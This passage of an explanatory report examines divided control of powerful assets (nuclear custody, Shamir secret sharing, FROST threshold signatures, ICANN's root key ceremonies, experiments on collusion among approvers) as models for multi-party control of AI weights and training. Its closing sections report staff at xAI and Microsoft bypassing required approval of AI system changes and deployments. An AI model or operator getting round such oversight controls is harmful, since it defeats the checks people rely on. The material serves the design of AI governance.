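A government can also divide control among its own organizations, giving the warheads to one and the missiles or aircraft to another. After World War II, the United States left its atomic bombs with a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, while the Air Force had the planes. President Truman made his remark about a "dashing lieutenant colonel" in 1948 while refusing to give the military custody of the bombs. Over the next decade or so, the military took over most of the weapons because it wanted them ready at short notice. The plan to store the Thor warheads separately failed for the same reason.

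The Soviet Union divided its nuclear force in Cuba in a similar way. General Nikolai Beloborodov commanded the warheads, and General Igor Statsenko commanded the missile division. The National Security Archive has published reports by both men. A missile officer who wanted to start a war would have needed warheads from Beloborodov's men. But both generals took their orders from Moscow, so the Soviet leadership could bring the warheads and missiles together whenever it chose.

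### The Russian briefcases

Russia's president has a briefcase, the Cheget, that connects him to the command network for nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, observers widely believe that the defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have one each. Russian military doctrine gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. It is much less clear whether he needs the minister or the chief of staff to carry it out.

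Published accounts conflict. According to *Strategic Command and Control*, an old, undated page by the Federation of American Scientists, any one of the three officials can authorize a launch, and the General Staff has direct access to the codes and could start an attack without political permission. According to The Spectator, the minister and the chief of staff could refuse to authenticate a president's order. Russian Life (2025) reports that after a warning of attack the president uses his briefcase to communicate with the other two, which could mean anything from asking their advice to needing their approval.

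If the president, the minister or the chief of staff can authorize a launch alone, the briefcases work like the old American pre-delegation. If all three must agree, the minister and the chief of staff each have a veto. That veto would be weak because the president could dismiss them, though perhaps not in time if enemy missiles were minutes away.

### Arkhipov and the B-59

On 27 October 1962, American ships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual version of the story, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could fire the torpedo only if all three senior officers agreed. He gave the order and one officer supported him, but Vasili Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) tells this story but warns that the details are controversial.

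Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same group, gave a different account in a 2012 interview with the National Security Archive. In his version, the B-59 had already surfaced to charge its batteries when American planes flew low overhead, with searchlights and gunfire. Savitsky thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

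That officer, Anatoly Leonenko, remembered it differently. He recalled that Savitsky did get below and order his men to prepare the torpedo before Arkhipov shouted down to stop, according to Peace News, which drew on a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy. The magazine also suggests that both the surface incident and the earlier underwater argument could have happened.

All of this rests on memories that became public more than 30 years later. Ketov wasn't aboard the submarine, and Arkhipov didn't mention his own role when he gave his only known public account, in a 1997 talk. The historian Sergey Radchenko drew attention to this reliance on oral testimony in 2024, according to the page *Vasily Arkhipov* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

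The three-officer rule is also doubtful. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedoes if the Americans attacked and holed their submarines. Arms Control Wonk (2010) calls the officers' agreement on the B-59 a "private compact", which suggests they made the rule themselves. None of these accounts mentions a lock that Arkhipov could have kept closed.

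Arkhipov probably helped prevent a launch. The evidence that he did it by casting a vote is much weaker than the evidence that he had a better view of the Americans and stayed calm. His position as chief of staff of the whole submarine brigade also helped, because Savitsky could not simply order him to be quiet or replace him.

### Which vetoes lasted

| Case | Who had the physical object | Who could do without the partner | Who could replace the keyholder | What happened |
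|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor | Britain had the missiles, the US the warhead key | Neither, unless British crews bypassed the US key | Each keyholder's own government | Lasted until Britain retired the missiles |
| NATO sharing | The US has the bombs, allies the aircraft | The US, using its own forces | Each keyholder's own government | Still in force |
| Quebec Agreement | The US had the bombs | The US | Each country for itself | Consent clause ended in 1948 |
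| Separate warheads | Two organizations in one state | Neither organization alone | The government above both | Often gave way to readiness |
| Russian briefcases | The General Staff reportedly has the codes | Unclear | The president | No public test |
| B-59 | The captain and crew | Probably the captain, if the crew obeyed | Nobody aboard | No launch, for disputed reasons |

In the vetoes that lasted, the keyholder's side controlled a part that the shared weapon needed, and the other side could not replace the keyholder. Britain had only the second protection under the Quebec Agreement. The United States could not dismiss the prime minister, but it had working bombs and could drop them without anything from Britain. Separate custody within one state gives each organization control of a necessary part, but it cannot stop a leader who commands both organizations and can replace either keyholder.

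Only two cases have lasted, and both involve allies who never seriously disagreed about firing the weapons they shared. Both also cover weapons that the United States could manage without. The Quebec Agreement covered the entire US nuclear arsenal, and the United States insisted on deciding alone whether to use it. This is a discouraging precedent for dividing an AI model's weights among several states, because the strongest state would have to share control of a system it badly wanted for itself.

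## How can a cryptographic key be divided so that no one can act alone?

Cutting a cryptographic key in two works badly, even though two people can each know part of a lock's combination, as with some American nuclear weapons. A key is a long secret number, often 128 binary digits, that a computer needs to decrypt a file or sign a message. If two people each hold 64 of the digits, each has to guess only the other 64. That takes at most 18 billion billion tries, which a government with enough computers could manage. If either person loses their half, anyone without that much computing power will probably never be able to decrypt the file.

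Padlocks work even less well for thresholds. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. The cabinet needs a separate lock for every possible group of five, which none of the five can open but everyone else can. Each scientist therefore carries a key for every group that leaves her out.

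### Secret sharing with a straight line

Shamir's solution, known as secret sharing, uses a curve instead of padlocks. For a 2-of-3 threshold, the curve is a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret. Each keyholder gets a different point on the line. Any two keyholders can use their points to draw the line and find the secret, but one keyholder alone cannot.

Suppose the secret is 7. A dealer, the person or computer that divides the secret, picks a slope at random and gets 5, so the line is f(x) = 7 + 5x. The dealer works modulo 17, dividing every result by 17 and keeping only the remainder.

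| Keyholder | 7 + 5x | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 5 |

Keyholders 1 and 3 can now recover the secret. The line goes from 12 to 5 between their two points, a change of −7, or 10 modulo 17. Those points are two steps apart, so the slope is 10 / 2 = 5. The secret is the line's value one step back from keyholder 1's point, which is 12 − 5 = 7.

On her own, Keyholder 1 knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 12. If it were 1, the slope would be 11, and so on. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick each slope. She can therefore learn nothing about the secret from her share, however much computing power she has.

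The remainders are essential. In ordinary arithmetic, keyholder 3 would hold 22 and know that the secret was 22 minus a multiple of three, which would leave only six candidates (1, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16).

Real keys need a prime number much larger than 17, because the prime must exceed the secret. For a 3-of-5 threshold, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. For a threshold of k, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. The dealer can add a keyholder later by handing out another point on the same curve, without changing anyone else's share.

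George Blakley published a different scheme in the same year. When three shares are required, each share is a plane in three-dimensional space, and the secret is the point where any three of the planes meet. Shamir considered this scheme somewhat less efficient than his own. Shamir thought threshold schemes were ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate, since the right k and n let a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block the action.

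### When the whole key is in one place

Secret sharing protects a key only while the key is in pieces. The dealer sees the whole key before dividing it and could keep a copy. The key is also whole again whenever the keyholders use it. Shamir imagined a company that requires three executives to sign each cheque. They put cards holding their shares into a machine, which rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Anyone who had tampered with the machine could save the key and sign cheques alone from then on.

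When people combine their shares to rebuild a key, the machine that holds it can do anything the key authorizes, not just the action they agreed on. If three executives rebuild a key to sign a $100 cheque, the machine could also sign one for $1 million while it holds the key.

Later cryptographers found ways to avoid both problems. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes threshold schemes in which several parties create, store and use a key together, but nobody ever combines it in one place.

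### A key that nobody has seen

Distributed key generation removes the dealer by having every keyholder deal part of the key. Suppose three keyholders each choose a secret line. Each one sends the other two their points on it, again modulo 17.

| Secret line | Keyholder 1 gets | Keyholder 2 gets | Keyholder 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholder 1: 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Keyholder 2: 4 + 3x | 7 | 10 | 13 |
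| Keyholder 3: 1 + x | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total (remainder) | 12 | 0 | 5 |

Each keyholder adds up one column. The totals are the same shares as before and lie on the line 7 + 5x, which is the sum of the three lines. The key is 7, but nobody chose it or knows it.

A saboteur could send numbers that do not lie on any line, and the others might find out only when they tried to use the key. Verifiable shares let each keyholder check a share on arrival. The sender publishes the numbers that define the line in a disguised form. For the line 7 + 5x, the sender could publish 8⁷ and 8⁵ as remainders after division by 103, which are 72 and 14. (Under this rule the powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps, so they fit arithmetic modulo 17.)

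Keyholder 1's share should be 7 + 5 = 12. To check it, she multiplies 72 by 14, the remainders when 8⁷ and 8⁵ are divided by 103. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product, 1,008, should leave the same remainder as 8¹². Both leave 81. A false share of 13 would have given 30.

Anyone could find the 7 by trying all 17 powers, because the numbers here are so small. If they were hundreds of digits long, no known method would find it in a useful time on an ordinary computer, but a large quantum computer could. Checking the shares this way therefore gives up some of the protection of plain secret sharing, which no computer can break.

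### Signing without rebuilding the key

A digital signature is a number that only someone with a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In a threshold signature, k keyholders produce the number together, each using only their own share of the private key. One well-known design is FROST (Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold), which the Internet Research Task Force specified in RFC 9591 in 2024.

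FROST uses a type of signature that is calculated by multiplying the private key by a "challenge", a number that depends on the message, and adding a one-time random number. Because the formula only adds and multiplies, each keyholder can calculate a piece of the signature.

Suppose keyholders 1 and 3 want to sign with the shares above. Each multiplies their share by a public weight that depends on who is signing. The weights here are 10 and 8, so keyholder 1 gets 10 × 12 = 120 (remainder 1) and keyholder 3 gets 8 × 5 = 40 (remainder 6). The remainders add up to the key, 7, but neither keyholder reveals their own.

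If the challenge is 3 and keyholders 1 and 3 pick the random numbers 4 and 11, keyholder 1 sends 4 + 3 × 1 = 7. Keyholder 3 sends 11 + 3 × 6 = 29, which is 12 modulo 17. The pieces add up to 19, or 2 modulo 17. One person with the whole key, 7, and the random number 15 would have got the same result, since 15 + 3 × 7 = 36 is also 2 modulo 17. The random numbers hide the 1 and the 6, so the signature reveals nothing about either share.

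FROST takes two rounds of messages. The signers first commit to their random numbers, then send their pieces of the signature. Each signer uses two random numbers instead of one to stop an attacker who opens many signing sessions at once and combines the results.

Threshold signing suits multi-party authorization better than rebuilding a key does, because each partial signature works for only one message. An official who helped to sign the approval for one AI training run would not have approved the next. The signatures also provide excellent records, but they only grant permission. If the machine that carries out the act can run without a valid signature, nothing technical enforces the requirement.

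RFC 9591 leaves key generation out of its main scope, though an appendix describes a method that uses a trusted dealer. A group could therefore follow the RFC correctly even if one person, acting as the dealer, had seen the whole key.

Keyholders can share decryption in much the same way. That keeps the key safe, but whoever receives the decrypted file can copy it. This matters a great deal for model weights, unless a computer can compute with them while they stay encrypted.

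### Replacing old shares

A thief could steal one share this year and another three years later. Shamir suggested changing the shares often while keeping the secret the same. To do this with the example above, the keyholders add a line that starts at zero, such as 4x. Their shares change from 12, 0 and 5 to 16, 8 and 0, but the new line, 7 + 9x, still starts at 7. A thief who combined keyholder 1's old share with keyholder 3's new one would calculate a secret of 1 instead of 7.

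In later designs, the keyholders replace their shares without a dealer by each contributing a line that starts at zero. This works only if enough of them delete their old shares, because two old shares can still be combined to recover the key.

Refreshing also solves the problem of a keyholder who leaves. A dismissed official may still have a copy of her share, but it becomes useless once her colleagues refresh theirs without her. But the same procedure could remove an honest objector. Any group large enough to use the key can make new shares for whomever it chooses and leave everyone else out, unless an outside rule or machine prevents it.

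### NIST's project in 2026

NIST had not yet standardized threshold cryptography by late 2026. In January it published Brandão and Peralta's call for researchers to submit designs for shared signing, decryption, key generation and related tasks. NIST received 60 short previews of submissions, including FROST, several methods of distributed key generation and one of verifiable secret sharing. The last preview talks took place on 13 October.

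The teams must next submit full specifications, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. As of November, NIST had listed no deadline. Experts will then examine the submissions in public, and their findings may inform recommendations. NIST's separate notes on the family of signatures that includes FROST have been in draft since August 2022.

Brandao (2025), in *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call*, says that submitters must prove their schemes secure against participants who actively cheat, but need only give technical arguments, not a full proof, for security against an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt as the protocol runs. A ruler trying to defeat a group of keyholders would be the second type of attacker, since he could see who was hesitating before deciding whom to threaten.

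People already use these methods without waiting for NIST. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) counts blockchain developers among the earliest widespread adopters of tools such as threshold computation. Quantum computers are a longer-term concern because a large one could forge FROST signatures. At least three of the teams in NIST's list are working on threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum attacks.

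### Choosing k and n

Suppose there are nine keyholders, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being corrupt. With a use threshold of six, an improper request succeeds if at least six are corrupt. There are 84 ways for exactly six of the nine to be corrupt, each with a probability of 0.1⁶ × 0.9³. Adding the chances of seven, eight and nine being corrupt gives a total probability of about 0.006%, or one in 15,600.

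If each keyholder is reachable 90% of the time, the chance that at least six are reachable when a proper request arrives is about 99.2%.

| Threshold | Corrupt group reaches it | Enough keyholders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | almost 100% |
| 3 of 9 | 5.3% | 99.9997% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 99.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 99.2% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 94.7% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.0000001% | 38.7% |

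Six of nine looks like a good choice on these numbers. Requiring seven would make abuse about 20 times rarer, but abuse is already rare, and one proper request in 19 would stall. Requiring all nine would cause most proper requests to fail and give every keyholder a veto they could sell.

The stop threshold needs a separate calculation. If any one of the nine can halt the system, and each has a one-in-ten chance of doing so wrongly, the chance of a wrongful halt is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Requiring two or three people reduces false alarms but raises the chance of missing a real danger. The last column of the next table assumes that each keyholder independently has a 50% chance of noticing the danger and voting to stop.

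| Keyholders needed to stop | Wrongful halt | Real danger halted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 61% | 99.8% |
| Two | 23% | 98.0% |
| Three | 5.3% | 91.0% |

Requiring two people to order a halt is probably better than requiring one if a halt is expensive, because false alarms fall by almost two-thirds and the group still catches nearly every real danger. Requiring only one is better if a missed danger could kill thousands of people and a false alarm wastes an afternoon.

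### Six shares and one boss

All these figures assume that each keyholder's chance of being corrupt is independent of the others'. Suppose one person controls six of the nine keyholders, perhaps because he can dismiss them, and has a one-in-ten chance of being corrupt. The system would still appear to have nine keyholders and a threshold of six, but if he is corrupt, he can reach that threshold without the other three. The chance of abuse is then 10%, the same as if he held the whole key himself and about 1,500 times higher than with independent keyholders.

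Even if he controlled only three keyholders, he would need only three of the other six to be corrupt. The chance of abuse would then be about 0.16%, 25 times the original figure.

Keyholders can also fail together without sharing a boss. Suppose one request in 50 arrives during a war or a panic, when each keyholder has a 60% chance of giving in. At least six would then give in about 48% of the time, so the overall chance of abuse is close to 1%. Almost all of the risk comes from these rare crises, and adding more keyholders of the same kind would not help much. It would even raise the risk slightly if the threshold stayed at six.

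Cryptography cannot detect when one person controls several shares, because reconstructing the key depends only on how many shares are combined. Shamir described a deliberate use of this property. If a company requires three shares to sign a cheque, it can give each executive one share, each vice-president two and the president three, so that the president can sign alone. A government could secretly get the same result by giving three shares to people who all take orders from one minister.

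### The internet's root key

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit, has used divided keys in public since 2010. It manages the top level of the domain name system, the directory that converts names such as example.com into the numerical addresses computers use. Digital signatures protect the directory from forgery. ICANN's *Inside the Room* explains that a root key signs a second key, which signs the data at the top of the directory. If someone broke that chain, users could land on malicious sites without noticing.

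ICANN keeps the root key in tamper-resistant devices at two secure facilities, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Its staff usually hold four signing ceremonies a year. IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the ceremonies, sets two thresholds in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). Staff need three of a site's seven Crypto Officers to activate a device. If a disaster destroyed the working equipment, they would need five of seven Recovery Key Share Holders to restore the key from its encrypted backups.

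The recovery group uses secret sharing in its original form. Each member has a smart card that holds one share of the key that unlocks the backups. Members keep their cards at home or in a bank, and must show once a year that the cards are still safe. The cards alone would not let anyone steal the root key, because the backups stay inside the facilities.

Each Crypto Officer keeps a metal key to a deposit box at the facility, which holds a smart card that helps to activate the device. The cards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy. This is less careless than the eight zeros on the Minuteman panel, because the protection comes from the safes, the boxes and the people watching rather than the PIN.

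A month or two before a ceremony, Verisign, the company that maintains the directory's top level, prepares a file with the keys it wants signed for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). On the day, two staff members open two safes, one with the officers' cards and the other with the signing devices. At least three officers unlock their boxes and put their cards into a device one at a time. The officers must stay in the room while the device is active.

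IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* assigns most of the work to an administrator, who follows a written script. An internal witness checks each step and records any departure from the script. Under the facility's rules, neither of them can be there alone. An outside auditor and a Verisign representative also attend, and members of the public can apply to watch. The public can also check the November 2026 ceremony afterwards, since IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides a recording of the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the annotated script and the computer logs.

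Departures from the ceremony script seem to be common and mostly harmless. In *DNS Root Key Signing*, published by LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, a Crypto Officer wrote that one ceremony was the first in two years with no departures.

The three-of-seven threshold is low. If each officer had an independent one-in-ten chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be 2.6%, compared with 0.02% for at least five. But failing to sign would also be dangerous, because the signatures expire, and if nobody renewed them, computers around the world would start rejecting the directory's answers. If each officer had an independent one-in-ten chance of being unreachable, at least three would still be available 99.98% of the time. ICANN can accept the lower threshold because three corrupt officers would still have to deceive the staff and the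 auditor and avoid being caught on camera.

The keyholders are more independent than most. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 active keyholders from 17 countries, including China, Zimbabwe and Chile, and only three are from the United States. They cannot be affiliated with Verisign, ICANN or the ICANN affiliate that operates the key. The original design by ICANN (2010) also excluded anyone affiliated with the US Department of Commerce, which oversaw the root at the time. But the organization that the keyholders are supposed to check also invites them to serve.

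ICANN would also find it hard to replace the root key quietly. It published a new one in January 2025, and most of the computers that check signatures accept a new key only after seeing it for 30 days, as CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains. ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, states that ICANN completed the change as planned, although some systems were reportedly affected.

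The arrangement is weakest against the government of the country where the equipment is kept. Both facilities are in the United States, and IANA's policy requires each to store everything needed to activate its devices. Someone who could drill open the officers' boxes would not need their metal keys. If the US government seized a building and forced open the safes, it could probably use the root key without any of the 21 keyholders. The rest of the world would very likely notice and could stop trusting the key, but no such remedy would exist for stolen model weights.

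## How well has shared approval worked in practice?

Shared approval has a mixed record. In one large experiment, bribery fell when someone was present who could report it. In another, corrupt deals became almost twice as common when they needed the consent of two officials instead of one. Outside the laboratory, approvers have relied on one another's checks, signed things they misunderstood and lost their keys. AI companies have also reported changes and tests that went ahead without the approval their own rules required.

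### Two officials and one bribe

The four-eyes principle, which requires two people to approve a decision, is a standard anti-corruption recommendation. But Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, could find no evidence that it worked. He tested it at the University of Munich with 192 participants, who played a bribery game for real money.

In the game, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, and the official received three times that amount. An official who accepted the bribe then chose whether to do the briber a favour. The favour earned the briber 16 units, but it cost the official 4 and the public 24. A selfish official would take the money and do nothing, so a selfish briber would never offer any. But the same players stayed together for ten rounds, and many learned to trust each other.

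In some groups, two officials decided together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. If that didn't resolve the disagreement, the refusal prevailed, so each official had a veto.

With one official, 25% of possible corrupt deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each received as much as a single official would have, and 42% when they had to split the bribe. If two officials had decided independently, each with a one-in-four chance of agreeing, about 6% of deals would have succeeded.

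The officials often gave up their vetoes. When each received a full bribe, they initially disagreed in 32% of cases, and almost three-quarters of those ended in a corrupt deal. When they split the bribe, just over half of the initial disagreements ended that way. Schikora also sorted 132 statements from the chats. More than half were about making more money from the briber in later rounds, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When one official raised that harm, an argument about future profits usually followed.

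This counts against the four-eyes principle, but less than it first seems to. An official who vetoed the favour at the last step still kept the bribe, so some of the officials who gave way may have been planning to cheat the briber rather than protect the public. Adding a second official mostly made the pair better at keeping a corrupt bargain. Both officials also profited from the same bribe, and nobody could catch or punish them. An approver who might lose her job would have more reason to refuse.

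Talking beforehand seems to have made officials much more likely to accept bribes together. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, put two officials in every game and varied only whether they could talk for 30 seconds before deciding. Individual officials accepted about half the bribes either way. Without the chat, both officials accepted 25% of bribes, the rate expected if they decided independently. With it, both accepted 41%, because they made the same choice 79% of the time instead of 50%. This was a student seminar paper whose 177 participants played for snacks, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But it shows how communication can make keyholders more likely to approve something harmful together, even if none of them becomes more corrupt individually.

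Horten compares two other experiments. In the first, run in China and Germany, Frank and colleagues had groups of three make the decisions for both the briber and the recipient, and let them talk. The extra people did not reduce corruption. In the second, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch required two bribers to agree without communicating. The second briber made no difference when participants played once, but bribes fell when they played repeatedly.

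Adding a decider increased corruption in Munich but reduced it in one version of a game without communication. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* gives the four-eyes principle as one of six examples of how anti-corruption measures can be costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

### Lying together

An approver often has to vouch for something that only she can see, which gives her a chance to lie. Weisel and Shalvi (2015) studied this with dice in *The collaborative roots of corruption*. In each of 20 rounds, one player rolled a die and reported a number. A second player saw the report, then rolled and reported a number too. Nobody could check either roll. If the reported numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros, so a pair of sixes paid €6 each.

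| Who played, and what the second player earned | Matching rolls reported |
|---|---|
| Honest players (expected) | 16.7% |
| One person in both roles | 55% |
| Two people, both paid the value of a match | 81.5% |
| Two people, the second paid €1 for any match | 61% |
| Two people, the second paid €1 whatever happened | 41.5% |

People lied a lot on their own, and pairs with a shared interest lied more. Paying the second player a fixed amount cut the number of reported matches roughly in half, although some second players still lied to help their partners.

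Brazen lying by one player also seems to have encouraged the other to lie. In the 20 pairs where both players earned the value of a match, five of the first players reported a six every time. All five of their partners reported a match every time, compared with only five of the other 15 second players. Weisel and Shalvi found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment in Britain.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 10,923 participants in 21 kinds of task. People lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased in later rounds. A committee that approves AI training runs for years could drift in the same way. People lied less when a third party would suffer for it, which is encouraging because many people might suffer if a committee wrongly approved a dangerous system. The tasks had no penalties for lying, so people would probably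 collude less often if they could go to prison for it.

Real conspirators also have to worry about betrayal. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma*, using a game in which players could cheat the experimenter together but also double-cross each other. Players who knew little about one another's past behaviour often betrayed their partners, and collaboration went badly. It went better when players could all see one another's records. Publishing how each keyholder votes helps the public hold them to account, but this result suggests it might also help corrupt keyholders find reliable partners.

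Collusion is common among the frauds that investigators uncover. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which 51.4% of frauds involved more than one person, and an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG in which 62% of 750 fraudsters colluded. These figures are consistent with second signatures preventing some fraud. When a payment needs two signatures, a dishonest clerk has to recruit or deceive a colleague. Nobody can count the clerks who give up at that point, and the frauds that still happen will include many with accomplices.

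### Relying on the other checker

Honest checkers can fail together too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argued that more guards might produce less security, for three reasons. Each new guard might be an insider who helps thieves, an example of a common-mode error, in which a single fault defeats several protections at once. Guards may do less because they expect their colleagues to do the work (social shirking). And managers who feel safer may take bigger risks (overcompensation).

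Two checkers can be worse than one if each makes less effort because the other is there, which is called social shirking. Suppose a careful person working alone catches 95% of errors. If two people share the job and shirking reduces each one's catch rate to 70%, together they miss 9% of errors (0.3²), compared with 5% for the person working alone. Each would have to catch about 78% for the pair to do as well, and more if they tend to overlook the same things.

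Sagan's argument was theoretical. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objected that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little to do with nuclear security and that planners should start by assessing the risks. But Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that it was wrong to assume guards don't affect one another's performance. He pointed out that the same problem arises whenever someone decides how many people to assign to a critical task, which would include choosing the number of keyholders.

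In August 2007, the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear-armed cruise missiles. Airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota had mistakenly loaded them onto a B-52 bomber, which flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The crew thought all the missiles on board were inert.

Four groups should have checked the missiles before the flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. If each group had an independent one-in-ten chance of missing the mistake, all four would miss it once in 10,000 flights. The last check fell to an officer in the bomber's crew. The missiles hung from two pylons, one under each wing, and the crew inspected only the pylon that carried the correct missiles. The nuclear weapons sat on the bomber at Barksdale for another nine hours. The crew that came to unload them followed the procedure and found the mistake.

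Social shirking may explain some of this, since each group knew that others would also check. The US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) also points to a decline since 1991 in the Air Force's attention to its nuclear mission, and in its nuclear experience and expertise. That decline would have weakened all four groups at once, even if none of them had relied on the others.

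The inspectors had missed the decline. General Larry Welch, who led the Defense Science Board's investigation, told senators that nuclear inspections had become too limited in scope to demonstrate readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. A later review by the board still recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board*.

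The other checker may also be a computer. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with advice that they believed came from an AI system. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers, and from 82% to 46% even among the most experienced. Keyholders who have to understand a request to use an AI system will probably be tempted to let another AI system summarize it. If they all use the same summary, one error could mislead all of them.

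People also pay less attention when they get too many requests. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of computerized drug safety warnings. Many of those warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable. But a person who has rightly dismissed 50 warnings in a row will find it hard to read the next one carefully. An AI company that asked its keyholders to approve every small experiment could train them to approve requests without reading them carefully.

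### Borrowed keys, false screens and lost shares

In March 2022, thieves took about $620 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals required approval from five of nine keyholders. But Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four of the keys. It could also use a fifth, because a separate community organization had let the company sign for it during a surge in traffic. Sky Mavis said that this arrangement ended in December 2021 but that nobody had revoked the permission.

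Compromising one company, Sky Mavis, was therefore enough to meet the 5-of-9 threshold. The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user could not withdraw money. Sky Mavis then raised the threshold to eight, so a thief with the company's four keys would need four more. The keyholders in the earlier arithmetic were correlated because they had a common boss, but at Ronin a temporary arrangement that everyone forgot was enough to link them.

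Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 even though several people had to approve the transaction. Their screens showed a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. Investigators traced the deception to the company that supplied the approval software. The FBI attributed this theft and the one from Ronin to North Korea.

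Bybit's approvers were present and apparently honest, and their keys worked as designed, but they did not meet NIST's condition for dual authorization because they could not detect an incorrect transaction. More approvers would not have helped if they had all seen the same false information on screen. Each approver needed a separate way to see, in plain language, what their signature would do.

Keyholders can also block a proper action by accident. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, used an encrypted voting system for its 2025 election. Three trustees each held a key share, and decrypting the result required all three. One trustee lost his share, so nobody could read the result and the association had to run the election again.

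For the second election, the IACR lowered the threshold from all three shares to two of three. The original rule gave the best possible protection against collusion, but it allowed one lost share to block the result.

### Approval bypassed inside AI companies

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, follows written instructions called a system prompt, which the company can change in minutes without retraining the model. In February 2025, users noticed that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it.

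In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization and bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock.

These accounts come from xAI itself, and a company in trouble has a reason to blame a rogue employee. xAI did not publicly name the person responsible for the May change, so outsiders can't tell whether a junior employee found a gap in the process or someone senior ignored the process. The difference matters because better software could close a gap but would do much less to stop a boss who can order an engineer to switch the software off.

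A joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI was supposed to approve major deployments of OpenAI's models. In 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had included an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

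There is no public evidence that the tests in India did serious harm. But they show that one partner with the model and the computers to run it can easily get around a rule that exists only on paper.

### Counting what did not happen

Failures of shared approval are much easier to find than successes. A theft is noticed because money is missing, but an employee who drops a bad idea because a colleague would have to approve it leaves no record. Companies also rarely publish the requests they refuse. A list of known cases will therefore make shared approval look worse than it is, though nobody can say by how much.

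Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can compare the same game with and without a check. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 2,506 people in nine countries in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*. Bribery fell substantially when they added a "Monitor" who could report and penalize it, because participants expected the Monitor to expose them. Unlike Schikora's second official, who shared in the bribe, the Monitor was there to catch the corrupt pair.

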